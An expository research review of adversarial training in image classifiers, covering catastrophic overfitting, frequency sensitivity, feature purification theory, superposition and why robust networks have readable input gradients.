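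Setting the Laplace-like filter to zero raised the real network's gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the failure. The same noise only slightly changed the outputs of the other three filters. Zeroing the filter is an intervention, so it is stronger evidence than a picture, and it shows that this filter caused most of the loss of alignment. But high alignment does not guarantee robustness, because a purely linear classifier has perfect alignment and can still be very easy to fool.

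The result also may not hold for deep networks. A ResNet-18 failed in the same way, with accuracy under PGD falling from 40.1% to 0.0% and alignment from 0.95 to 0.05, but the paper could not trace the failure to particular filters.

Later work suggests that the failure need not begin in the first layer. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of a ResNet-18 every 100 batches during one-step training. Between two successive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights gradually from their running average, which was still robust, to their collapsed values. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while the network lost about 70% of its robust accuracy. Pan argues that the weights drift in directions that barely change the training loss, and gives one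 example that involves only the last layer. Grabinski links the same failure to a rise in aliasing, so fine detail may still play a part in deep networks, though not necessarily through one conspicuous filter.

### Robust networks at low frequencies

If robust networks only ignored fine detail, an attacker could use coarse patterns instead. Several experiments show that these networks are vulnerable to such coarse, low-frequency perturbations.

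Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 test images and recorded the error for each frequency. The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, while an adversarially trained network was far less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest ones. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) reports the same trade-off for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10. According to *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), Tsuzuku and Sato also found in 2019 that adversarially trained networks are sensitive to low-frequency noise.

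The waves in Yin and colleagues' test had a Euclidean length of 4, more than twice that of any l-infinity perturbation at 8/255. They also were not optimised to fool the network. The experiment therefore measures sensitivity to large, fixed patterns, which is different from robust accuracy. Common corruptions show a similar pattern:

| CIFAR-10 test images | Standard network | Adversarially trained network |
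|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Speckle noise | 70.4% | 81.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 82.1% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% |

Noise adds fine detail and blur removes it, and the robust network handles both better than the standard network does. Fog and contrast changes mostly alter low frequencies. The robust network's 17-point deficit on fog is about twice its deficit on unaltered images, so its lower general accuracy doesn't explain it. Its 5-point deficit on contrast is smaller than its deficit on unaltered images and is weak evidence by itself.

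The perturbations an attack produces also depend on the network. Yin and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against the standard network were spread evenly over all frequencies. Those against the robust network were concentrated at low frequencies, much like natural images.

In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) restricted an l-infinity attack on ImageNet images to the lowest 18% of frequency components. They tested it on an adversarially trained network, both by itself and with the image-cleaning steps from the four best defences in a 2017 competition applied first. These defences were about as vulnerable to the attack as an undefended network, and the winning defence's cleaning step gave no additional protection.

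Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to current robust networks. The bound was 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet value, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the low-frequency changes were visible. The adversarially trained network had also learned from one-step attacks made on other networks, which is weaker training than PGD. When Sharma and colleagues attacked the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues at 8/255, restricting the frequencies weakened the attack. Its success rate fell from 54.6% with all frequencies to 26.5% with the lowest 4 by 4 components. The network misclassified 12.9% of images even without an attack. Sharma and colleagues suggest that 32 by 32 images are too small to have a rich range of frequencies.

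### The dataset determines which frequencies matter

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, removed one frequency component at a time from CIFAR-10 images and measured how the class score changed. Robust networks depended mostly on low frequencies, while the standard network also used middle and high ones. They concluded that this shift toward low frequencies explains robustness.

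Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues dispute the conclusion in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021), after repeating the test on ImageNet and on TinyImageNet, a smaller dataset derived from it. They found the shift on CIFAR-10, but standard networks on the other two datasets already favoured low frequencies. They also calculated which frequencies in a perturbation most affect the output. For standard networks, these were high on CIFAR-10 and low to middle on the other datasets, where adversarial training only concentrated them further. Shrinking the ImageNet pictures did not remove the difference, which counts against Sharma and colleagues' suggestion that image size is responsible.

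The datasets also differ in how much accuracy depends on low frequencies. When Maiya and colleagues randomly removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2 points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet.

Maiya and colleagues then attacked the networks with l-infinity-bounded perturbations at single frequencies. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against the standard network and low-frequency attacks worked best against the robust one. On ImageNet, adversarial training improved robustness at every frequency, including low ones. The ImageNet result seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues, but both can be right because Maiya and colleagues used a bound of 4/255 and a different form of adversarial training.

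Studies disagree about which frequencies attacks change most, and some of the disagreement may come from how they measure the change. Wang and colleagues report that attacks on CIFAR-10 mostly change middle and high frequencies, but they divided each change by the strength of the original image at that frequency. Because photographs are weak at high frequencies, a perturbation spread evenly over the spectrum would look high-frequency on this measure. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) reports that clean and attacked images differ mainly at low frequencies.

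Training against selected frequencies gives stronger evidence about cause. Maiya and colleagues varied how much of the training perturbation came from the lower and upper halves of the frequency spectrum. On ImageNet, putting more into the lower half generally raised robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply, because the network was no longer learning to resist high-frequency attacks. Resistance to fine perturbations is an important part of robustness on CIFAR-10, but we can't assume the same explanation holds for photographs of ordinary size.

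Low sensitivity to fine detail is also not enough to make a network robust. Huang and colleagues examined a classifier built on the internal features of a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. On CIFAR-10, the classifier relied little on high frequencies, much like an adversarially trained network. It resisted small perturbations better than a standard network but still needed adversarial training to reach competitive robustness.

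### Smooth filters can keep strong edges

A filter described as smooth may still contain an abrupt edge, because speckle and edges occupy different parts of the spectrum. For example, the row of seven weights (−1, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, 1) detects a change from dark to bright. Its response is 4.8 to stripes that repeat every eight pixels and zero to stripes that repeat every two. Adding speckle, by alternately raising and lowering the weights by 0.2, leaves the response to the wide stripes at 4.8 but increases the response to the narrow ones to 1.4.

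Removing the speckle would make this filter smoother and its edge easier to see, so a viewer could reasonably call the result sharper. This fits the edge filters in Chen and colleagues' robust AlexNet. A network can block fine texture and still detect object outlines because an abrupt boundary between two large areas has most of its energy at low frequencies.

Speckle raises the sum of absolute weights, which the L1 penalty measures, only from 6.0 to 6.2. It enlarges some of the large weights and shrinks others, and these changes cancel. The whole increase comes from the central weight, which was zero before. Speckle therefore adds much more to the L1 penalty where a filter would otherwise be blank than where the main pattern is strong.

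The frequency account fits single-weight filters much less well, because they leave fine detail intact. Yet these filters are common in robust CIFAR-10 networks, which show the clearest shift away from fine detail. Where a network relies on such filters, later layers must produce the shift, for instance through a second-layer filter that averages neighbouring outputs.

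## How adversarial training cleans filters already learned

Removing speckle from an edge filter leaves the edge intact, so a robust filter could be a standard filter with a small part removed. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) built a theory of adversarial training on this idea in *Feature Purification*. They argue that adversarial training mostly keeps existing features and adds few new ones. In their account, ordinary training finds a large part of each robust feature but also adds a faint combination of nearly all the other features, the dense mixture. Adversarial training removes this mixture, which they call feature purification. They prove this for a simple network and a mathematical model of images, and their experiments look for the same effect in real networks.

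### Images as sums of a few features

The theory uses sparse coding, a common model of images, speech and text. It treats each image as the sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, plus noise:

$$x = Mz + \xi$$

Here x is the list of d pixel values, the columns of M are d patterns called features, z gives the strength of each feature, and ξ is random noise. The features have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. In a typical image, only about k of the d strengths are nonzero, and these can be positive or negative, with an absolute value of at least 1/√k. In photographs, the features might be edges at many positions and angles, most of them absent from any one picture.

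The label depends on all the features:

$$y = \mathrm{sign}\Bigl(\sum_j w^\star_j z_j\Bigr)$$

The constants w* are all of similar size, so each feature that is present counts about equally toward one of two classes.

A linear classifier that adds up all d votes is correct on every noiseless image. But an attacker can change its answer with a perturbation of length about 1/√d by shifting all d features slightly in the same direction. A classifier that ignores any feature weaker than half of 1/√k counts only the k features present in the image, and it withstands perturbations much shorter than 1/√k. With d = 10,000 features and k = 25 of them present, 1/√d is 0.01 and 1/√k is 0.2.

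A ReLU with a suitable bias can do this filtering. The thresholding filters for digits work the same way, except that they threshold the brightness of a pixel instead of the strength of a pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that some threshold-like step is necessary in their model, because no linear classifier or low-degree polynomial can be robust to the perturbations that a trained ReLU network withstands.

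### One main feature and a dense mixture

The network in the theory has a single hidden layer. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of all the pixels and passes it through a ReLU, so a neuron's weights act like a filter as large as the image. By chance, some neurons' random starting weights match one feature slightly better than the others. Training amplifies that small advantage until the feature dominates. Leaving out constants and the overall scale, such a neuron's weights after ordinary training are

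$$w \approx M_j + \frac{k}{d}\sum_{j' \ne j} w^\star_{j'} M_{j'}$$

The first term is the main feature and the second is the dense mixture.

Suppose an image contains 25 of 10,000 possible features, each at a size of 0.2, so that the image has length 1. If every w* is 1, each mixture weight is 25/10,000, or 0.0025. Only the weights for the 25 features present matter, and each contributes 0.2 × 0.0025, or 0.0005, with a positive or negative sign. These contributions partly cancel, so their total is typically about 0.0025, far less than the 0.2 that the neuron gets from its main feature when that feature is present.

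A perturbation a tenth as long as the image, in the direction of the mixture, changes each of the 10,000 features by only 0.001. But these changes add up, moving the mixture's response by 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.0025 = 0.025, ten times as much as the image does.

A shift of 0.025 is small next to 0.2, but it matters because all the neurons have nearly the same mixture and so shift the same way. Suppose the network has one neuron for each feature and a threshold of 0.1. The 25 active neurons each contribute 0.1 to the score, with varying signs, so the score is typically about 0.5 in size. The attack moves it by 25 × 0.025, or 0.625, which is enough to reverse a typical answer. If the neurons had no mixtures, the same perturbation would move the score by only 0.025.

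An attacker could still change this small network's score by 0.5 after purification, by directing the whole perturbation at the 25 features that are present and changing each by 0.02. Against the network with mixtures, the best attack combines both methods and changes the score by about 0.82. The theorems concern the limit of ever more features, and the gap widens slowly as features are added. In the theorems' explicit case, where k is d^0.36, the mixture attack's advantage grows only as d^0.04 by this simplified count.

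### Why gradient descent keeps adding the mixture

The mixture builds up because it is slightly helpful. Its response to an image is proportional to the sum of all the votes, plus noise, and the sign of that sum is the label. Strengthening the mixture therefore nudges the network towards the right answer on average. In the gradient for a neuron's weights, the component along the mixture is approximately

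$$-\bigl\langle \nabla_{w} L,\; M w^\star \bigr\rangle \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\, s \cdot \mathbb{1}_{\text{on}} \cdot |\langle w^\star, z\rangle| \,\bigr] \;\ge\; 0$$

where s is again the slope of the loss, and the middle factor is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 otherwise. Nothing inside the average can be negative, so each step of gradient descent pushes the weights further in this direction.

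The direction would make a poor classifier by itself, because the noise can be as strong as the image and would swamp its signal. Gradient descent still moves the weights along it, because doing so slightly lowers the loss from their current values. Even a network that started from pure features would pick up mixtures if ordinary training continued. Natural images barely excite these mixtures, so ordinary training doesn't remove them. Adversarial training does, because attacked images excite them strongly.

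The result holds with unlimited training images, with weight decay and after a very large number of steps, so overfitting can't be the cause. A purified network would do equally well on unaltered images, but ordinary training doesn't reach it. The result does depend on the structure of the data. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that for some other kinds of data, such as well-behaved Gaussian mixtures with linear labels, ordinary gradient descent already finds the most robust classifier.

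The theory also explains why adversarial examples for one network often fool another. The direction of the mixture depends on the data and labels but hardly at all on the random starting weights, so separately trained networks have the same weakness.

### What the theorems prove

In the first theorem, ordinary training gives almost perfect accuracy on clean images but almost zero accuracy under small l2 attacks. In the second, adversarial training continues from that trained network and gives almost perfect accuracy under every l2 perturbation up to a radius just under 1/√k, even if training uses only the fast gradient method, a one-step attack. The weights barely change during adversarial training. As d grows, the squared length of the total change becomes a vanishing fraction of the weights' own squared length.

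These results need strong assumptions. The network has two layers, its output weights are fixed, and its ReLUs come in symmetric pairs, so that reversing the sign of an image reverses the score. The biases follow a preset schedule instead of being learned. The features are orthogonal, though the results extend to nearly orthogonal ones. The proof also starts adversarial training from a standard network, because two networks trained separately could differ in many ways unrelated to robustness. For adversarial training from random weights, the theory suggests only that the network should avoid learning mixtures in the first place.

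For l-infinity attacks, the sum of the absolute values in each column and each row of M must also stay nearly constant as images grow. The column sum is the L1 norm of a feature, and a filter's L1 norm determines how far an l-infinity attack can move its output. This condition rules out features spread thinly over the whole image. Under it, a standard network fails at a radius of about 1/k², while an adversarially trained one withstands a radius of about 1/k^1.75.

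The L1 norm may also explain why mixtures would be especially useful to an l-infinity attacker. Suppose the main feature in the example covers 100 pixels with weights of 0.1, so its length is 1 and its L1 norm is 10. If the mixture, which has a length of 0.25, is spread evenly over 10,000 pixels, each of its weights is only 0.0025, but their absolute values add up to 25. Adding the mixture would therefore lengthen the filter by about 3% but more than triple its L1 norm.

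*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (Xing, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the best possible solutions rather than following the steps of training. It shows that many two-layer networks have nearly the lowest loss on clean data, but that a nearly minimal adversarial loss requires almost every neuron to respond to a single feature. An attacker can then alter only the features already present in an image, whereas a neuron that combines features also exposes the absent ones. However, the result covers networks whose neurons each combine a limited number of about equally strong features, which is a different kind of impurity from one strong feature mixed with thousands of faint ones.

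### Filters before and after adversarial training

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for purification in the 11 by 11 first-layer filters of an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. In their pictures, the filters keep recognisable patterns after adversarial training but look cleaner.

They also measured how much the filters changed, using the correlation between two sets of weights:

$$\theta(w, w') = \frac{|\langle w, w'\rangle|}{\|w\|_2\,\|w'\|_2}$$

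A correlation of 1 means two filters have the same pattern, up to scale and sign, and 0 means they are unrelated. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest 0.2 as a rough guide for "low" and 0.8 for "high". In AlexNet and ResNet-34, most filters had a low correlation with their random starting weights, and different filters had a low correlation with each other. The correlation between a filter's weights before and after adversarial training was high.

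In the ResNet-34 experiment, the standard weights gave over 80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while the adversarially trained weights gave over 65% clean accuracy and over 42% robust accuracy. The attack had an l2 radius of 1, and the training also added random noise to the images. A modest rotation of the filters accompanied a large gain in robustness.

Two details weaken this evidence. First, a correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the standard filter's squared length outside the direction of the robust one. In the worked example, removing the whole mixture would give a correlation of 0.97. Second, the ResNet-34 procedure made small changes more likely. For each layer under study, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the earlier layers at robust weights and trained the rest normally, which still gave 0% robust accuracy. They then trained the remaining layers adversarially, stopping once accuracy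 matched that of a fully adversarially trained network. They explain that with weight decay, longer training could change individual filters too much, and two filters could swap places.

Starting adversarial training from a standard network at least does no harm. The table gives ResNet-34's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets. Ordinary training alone gave 0.0% robust accuracy and 93.9% clean accuracy.

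| Attack used in training and testing | From random weights | From a standard network |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 61.4% (82.3%) | 61.9% (83.9%) |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 45.7% (71.6%) | 46.0% (73.7%) |
| l2, radius 0.5 | 59.8% (78.3%) | 60.0% (79.2%) |
| l2, radius 1 | 42.3% (64.3%) | 42.2% (65.5%) |

The similar results are compatible with purification, but they don't show that the two starting points lead to similar filters. Most of the filter experiments used the l2 attack of radius 1. In the comparison that includes l-infinity training, stronger attacks produced cleaner patterns, but the comparison shows the 27th convolutional layer of ResNet-34, so it provides little evidence about first-layer filters.

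Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the sparse coding model itself by rebuilding CIFAR-10 images as weighted sums of the robust AlexNet's first-layer filters, placed at different positions. In the examples they show, about 4% of the weights or fewer were non-zero on average. Across 100 images, standard filters also allowed sparse reconstructions, but robust filters needed fewer non-zero weights for the same quality. Attacks on the standard network took more of the robust filters to rebuild than attacks on the robust network did. This last result is the most informative because the theory predicts that attacks on a standard network use very many features at once.

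A more direct test would subtract each robust filter from its standard version and compare the differences across filters. In the theory, these differences point in nearly the same direction, whereas remnants of random starting weights would be unrelated. Allen-Zhu and Li report no such comparison. The test would also help distinguish purification from the loss of fine detail, since purification removes a mixture of all features, which should contain coarse patterns as well as fine ones.

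### Filters that change too much

Purification fits well with the large ImageNet filters in Itazuri et al. and Chen et al., because many of the robust networks' filters resemble those of standard networks.

This account fits the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues badly, because its first layer uses only three filters, each with a single weight. The correlation between a single-weight filter and a 5 by 5 filter of equal weights is 0.2, the value that Allen-Zhu and Li use for unrelated filters. The 29 unused filters had lost their main pattern along with any mixture. The robust CIFAR-10 filters that only sum the three colours at one position also fit the account badly. Their correlation with a 3 by 3 edge filter is at most about 0.4, so if they began as edge filters, adversarial training did much more than clean them.

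The standard filters do not already consist mainly of one large weight, so treating single pixels as the features of a digit image does not save the theory. A single-weight filter would then be perfectly pure, but the theory would also require the standard filters to be dominated by one weight before adversarial training.

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024), which shares an author with *Feature Purification*, offers a theory that allows for larger changes. It models images as a mix of robust features, which are sparse and resist perturbation, and non-robust features, which are dense and easy to perturb. Under ordinary training, a two-layer convolutional network learns mainly the non-robust features. Adversarial training strengthens the robust features and suppresses the non-robust ones. This theory describes the MNIST first layer better than purification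 does, because adversarial training replaces most of the filters' content there.

Neurons may also lack a single main feature to begin with. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Averaging* that when data form clusters, gradient descent can make each neuron learn an average of several cluster centres. An attacker can then perturb an input against this average. Their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 support this account. They suggest using more detailed labels, which would encourage the network to keep the features separate without adversarial training.

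### Superposition

Neurons can also mix features because of superposition, which is when a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Three features can't all be at right angles in a two-dimensional space, so at least two of them must overlap, and activating one of those slightly activates the other. Networks can tolerate this interference if few features are present at once.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Without superposition, the reconstruction of the first feature depends on the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), which resembles a main feature plus a dense mixture, and an attacker can change the reconstructed first feature by making small changes to all the other inputs. The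 networks were tested with l2 attacks one tenth the length of the average input. Vulnerability to these attacks rose more than threefold as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features stored per dimension.

Despite the similarity, the causes differ. Allen-Zhu and Li's dictionary has exactly as many features as dimensions, all at right angles, so its mixtures arise without superposition. In their theory, a purified network also loses no accuracy on clean images, whereas a network that gives up superposition has to represent fewer features. Real networks do lose clean accuracy, as the ResNet-34 table shows. This counts against purification as a complete explanation, although giving up useful but faint texture would also lower clean accuracy.

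The correlation in the toy networks doesn't prove that superposition causes the vulnerability, because a network that represents more features also has more features for an attacker to manipulate. Elhage and colleagues hesitate to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice. They briefly tried adversarial training and found that it reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks with a norm 80% of the input's.

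Gorton and Lewis (2025) take a stronger position in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and varied how often each feature was present. Rarer features led to more superposition and more vulnerability, except for a dip in vulnerability when the network stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks they compared in detail, the average interference was half as large in the robust network. Robust networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

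Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly in ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. They trained sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's outputs from a small number of active features. The reconstructions were more accurate for networks trained against stronger l2 attacks, which they took as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but a network that ignores fine texture may also have simpler outputs, which would be easier to reconstruct whether or not its features overlap.

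*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) reports the most controlled experiments. Its toy classifier passes evidence for several classes through a narrow layer, and the overlaps between classes exactly determine the best attacks. PGD found almost the same perturbations as those attacks, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. With a two-dimensional layer, increasing the number of classes per dimension from two to four reduced robust accuracy from 75.8% to 11.1%.

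Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. When this layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under l-infinity attacks of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Removing most of the overlap in that layer therefore left the network almost as easy to fool. They argue from these results that the vulnerability isn't just due to low capacity, and they conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

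There is little evidence that superposition shapes first-layer filters. The narrow layer in these transformers is at the far end of the network. Elhage and colleagues cite the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 as a place where many neurons correspond to single features. In Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 experiments, PGD attacks increased the number of active features from 36 to 40 after the first convolution, but from 126 to 351 in the last stage.

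## How first-layer filters relate to input gradients that people can read

Adversarial training changes a network's input gradients as well as its filters. The input gradient of a standard network looks like coloured noise when drawn as a picture, while that of a robust network often shows the outlines of the object in the photograph. Researchers call such readable gradients perceptually aligned. Clean filters and readable gradients often occur in the same networks, but by the chain rule, the filters only partly determine the gradients.

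### The gradient as a sum of filters

Let zₖ(p) be the weighted sum plus bias that filter k computes at position p. Backpropagation starts from the loss L and works back to the first layer, where it gives the derivative of L with respect to each zₖ(p). Write gₖ(p) for this derivative, the signal from the deeper layers. It is zero wherever the ReLU after the filter is off. A pixel at position q lies under cell u of the filter when the filter sits at q − u, so the derivative for colour c of that pixel is

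$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_c(q)} = \sum_k \sum_u g_k(q-u)\, w_{k,c}(u)$$

Backpropagation places a copy of every first-layer filter at every position, multiplies each copy by the backpropagated signal at that position, and adds up the copies. A WideResNet-34-10 has 16 first-layer filters and a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 positions, so the input gradient is a sum of 16,384 small overlapping copies.

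The convolution theorem applies here too. At each spatial frequency, the gradient's content is the sum of the signals' content multiplied by the filters' responses:

$$\hat G_c(f) = \sum_k \hat g_k(f)\,\hat w_{k,c}(f)$$

If no first-layer filter responds to a frequency, the input gradient contains none of it, regardless of the image or the deeper layers. A blur filter removes the finest stripes from the gradient signal passing back through it, while a single-weight filter passes them on at full strength. The single-weight filters in robust CIFAR-10 networks therefore don't make the gradient smoother, so any smoothness must come from the other filters or the deeper layers.

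The filters also limit colour in the gradient. If every filter has the same weights for red, green and blue, the gradient is grey. The many black-and-white filters that Chen and colleagues found in robust ImageNet networks should therefore make gradients less colourful. But even one filter that passes colour or fine detail can restore it to the gradient if that filter's signals are large.

First-layer filters can't determine whether the gradient looks like a dog or a car. If we compute the gradients of the "dog" and "car" scores for the same network and photograph, the filters are identical in both calculations, so every difference between the two gradients comes from the signals. A 7 by 7 copy of a filter also covers only 0.1% of a 224 by 224 image, so an outline appears only if the signals at many positions fit together.

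### Tidy filters with noisy gradients

Recognisable first-layer filters are not enough to make input gradients readable. Standard ImageNet networks have clear edge filters and colour blobs in their first layer, though often with some speckle, but their input gradients still look like noise.

Results from a technique called SmoothGrad suggest that the noise comes mostly from the signals. SmoothGrad averages the input gradients of many noisy copies of one image. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) lists it among the ways to get readable gradients, because the averaged pictures tend to look sharper than a standard network's ordinary gradient. Since the gradient is a sum of filters multiplied by signals, SmoothGrad averages the signals and does not change the filters. Much of the noise must then come from signals that change erratically when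 the image changes slightly.

Where the gradient is large also depends on the signals, because a filter has the same weights everywhere. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured this on 10,000 ImageNet images by correlating the size of the gradient at each pixel with the strength of the edges there, both on a logarithmic scale. The correlation was −0.44 for a standard network and +0.57 for an adversarially trained one. The standard network's gradient was largest in flat regions, and the robust network's was largest along edges. (Both were vision transformers of a type called Swin, not convolutional networks.)

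Blurring a standard network's input gradient tests how much smoother first-layer filters could do by themselves. Blurring every first-layer filter during backpropagation, with the signals held fixed, has exactly the same effect as blurring the finished gradient. If the blurred gradient doesn't show the object, smoother filters would not have revealed it either. The test doesn't account for how smoother filters would also change the signals in a real network.

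### Readable gradients in robust networks

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues plotted the loss gradients of standard and adversarially trained networks. They were the first to report that the gradients of adversarially trained networks line up with features that people notice, such as edges. They reasoned that adversarial training makes a network ignore small pixel changes that people also ignore, so its sensitivity to changes in an image becomes more like a person's.

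*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Tran, 2019) gives a stronger demonstration by following the gradient for many steps to raise an image's score for a chosen class. With only one robust classifier for each dataset, this method generated new images, filled in missing regions, increased resolution and turned one kind of object into another, though nobody had trained the classifiers to produce images. The same procedure on a standard network gives a grainy version of the starting picture.

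These results could have been a peculiarity of adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, therefore tried randomised smoothing, a different route to robustness. A smoothed classifier averages a network's outputs over random noise added to the image:

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\bigl[f(x+\eta)\bigr]$$

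The average changes only gradually as the image changes, so one can guarantee that no l2 perturbation below a certain size alters the answer. Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet images and estimated each gradient from 20 noise samples. They allowed the image to change by an l2 distance of up to 40, the same distance as changing every pixel value by about 26/255. The resulting images resembled the target class, as they did for an adversarially trained network.

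The pictures often lacked coherence, though. For example, one synthesised solar dish consisted of several overlapping dishes. The procedure scattered features of the class around the image when σ was 0.25, but tended to produce one whole object when σ was 1. The first-layer filters are unlikely to explain this difference, because the arrangement of features across an image depends on the deeper layers.

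Averaging over noise smooths the gradients directly, as in SmoothGrad, so the method itself produces part of this result. The result still shows that readable gradients don't require adversarial examples in training. Kaur and colleagues did not establish the cause.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, propose a geometric explanation. Consider a linear classifier that takes the sign of w·x. Its input gradient is w for every image. The l2 distance from an image x to the decision boundary, where the answer changes, follows the same rule as for a single filter:

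$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|_2} = \|x\|_2\,|\cos\theta|$$

where θ is the angle between the image and the gradient. The distance is greatest when the gradient is a scaled copy of the image. Being robust and having a gradient that looks like the input are then the same thing.

Etmann and colleagues define a network's alignment by the same formula, with the gradient of the winning class's score in place of w. A ReLU network's score equals the inner product of the image and the score's gradient, plus a term from the biases. The link between alignment and robustness weakens as the bias term grows, and when the gradient of the closest rival class matters. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses the same distance formula and concludes that the distance can't exceed the length of the image plus an allowance for the biases.

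To test the idea, Etmann and colleagues used a penalty on the input gradient instead of adversarial examples. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at several penalty strengths. Across networks, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the decision boundary on both datasets, though it levelled off on MNIST. Across individual images, the two were closely correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the explanation therefore holds for comparisons between networks but doesn't predict which images have readable gradients.

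The measure is also crude because it depends on how one encodes the image, for instance on whether black is 0 or −1. On MNIST, where black is 0, the background contributes nothing to the product, even if the gradient there is informative.

The argument also gives a different result for l-infinity attacks, which Etmann and colleagues didn't test. As with individual filters, the best gradient against l2 attacks is a copy of the image, but the best gradient against l-infinity attacks is nonzero only at the brightest pixel. So the argument doesn't explain why l-infinity training would produce gradients that resemble whole objects.

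### Directions that leave the set of natural images

Srinivas and colleagues explain readable gradients through the geometry of natural images, without requiring the gradient to resemble the image itself. Almost every grid of pixel values looks like static, and natural images occupy a thin curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all grids. Some small changes to a photograph, such as a slight change in an animal's pose, keep it on this surface, but most move it off.

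Split the input gradient of a score f into a part along the surface and a part pointing off it. For small random noise u, the change in the score is approximately the gradient times u, so

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\bigl(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\bigr)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\bigl(f(x+u)-f(x)\bigr)^2} \;\approx\; \frac{\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

The left side is small when the network is robust mainly to changes that leave the surface. The right side is small when the gradient lies almost within the surface. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent in the limit of small noise. The theorem is close to a restatement, given how short the derivation is. The harder question is why robust training should produce either condition.

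Their main argument is that training with a penalty on the gradient removes the off-surface part of the gradient first. The penalty applies equally in every direction, but a classifier needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell classes apart, while it can lose sensitivity in other directions without misclassifying any natural image. They also prove that the gradients of an ideal classifier lie along the part of the image that carries information about the label, and not along an irrelevant background.

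They tested this with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, estimating the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. With each of gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and l2 adversarial training, the networks first became less sensitive to off-surface noise, while their sensitivity along the surface stayed about constant. Stronger training also reduced their sensitivity along the surface, and accuracy dropped steeply at the same time.

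To measure readability without human judges, they compared each gradient with the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image to make it more realistic. Similarity rose with robustness up to a peak, then declined in the networks that had lost accuracy. The most robust network therefore does not always have the most readable gradients, a result one would not expect from Etmann and colleagues' account.

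This is the best-supported explanation so far, although Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training must have this effect. If this explanation is right, the first-layer filters play a limited role. Adding fine speckle to an image moves it off the surface of natural images, and a smooth first layer removes some of that speckle from every gradient. Adding a coarse pattern in the wrong place also moves an image off the surface, but only deeper layers can remove such patterns from the gradient.

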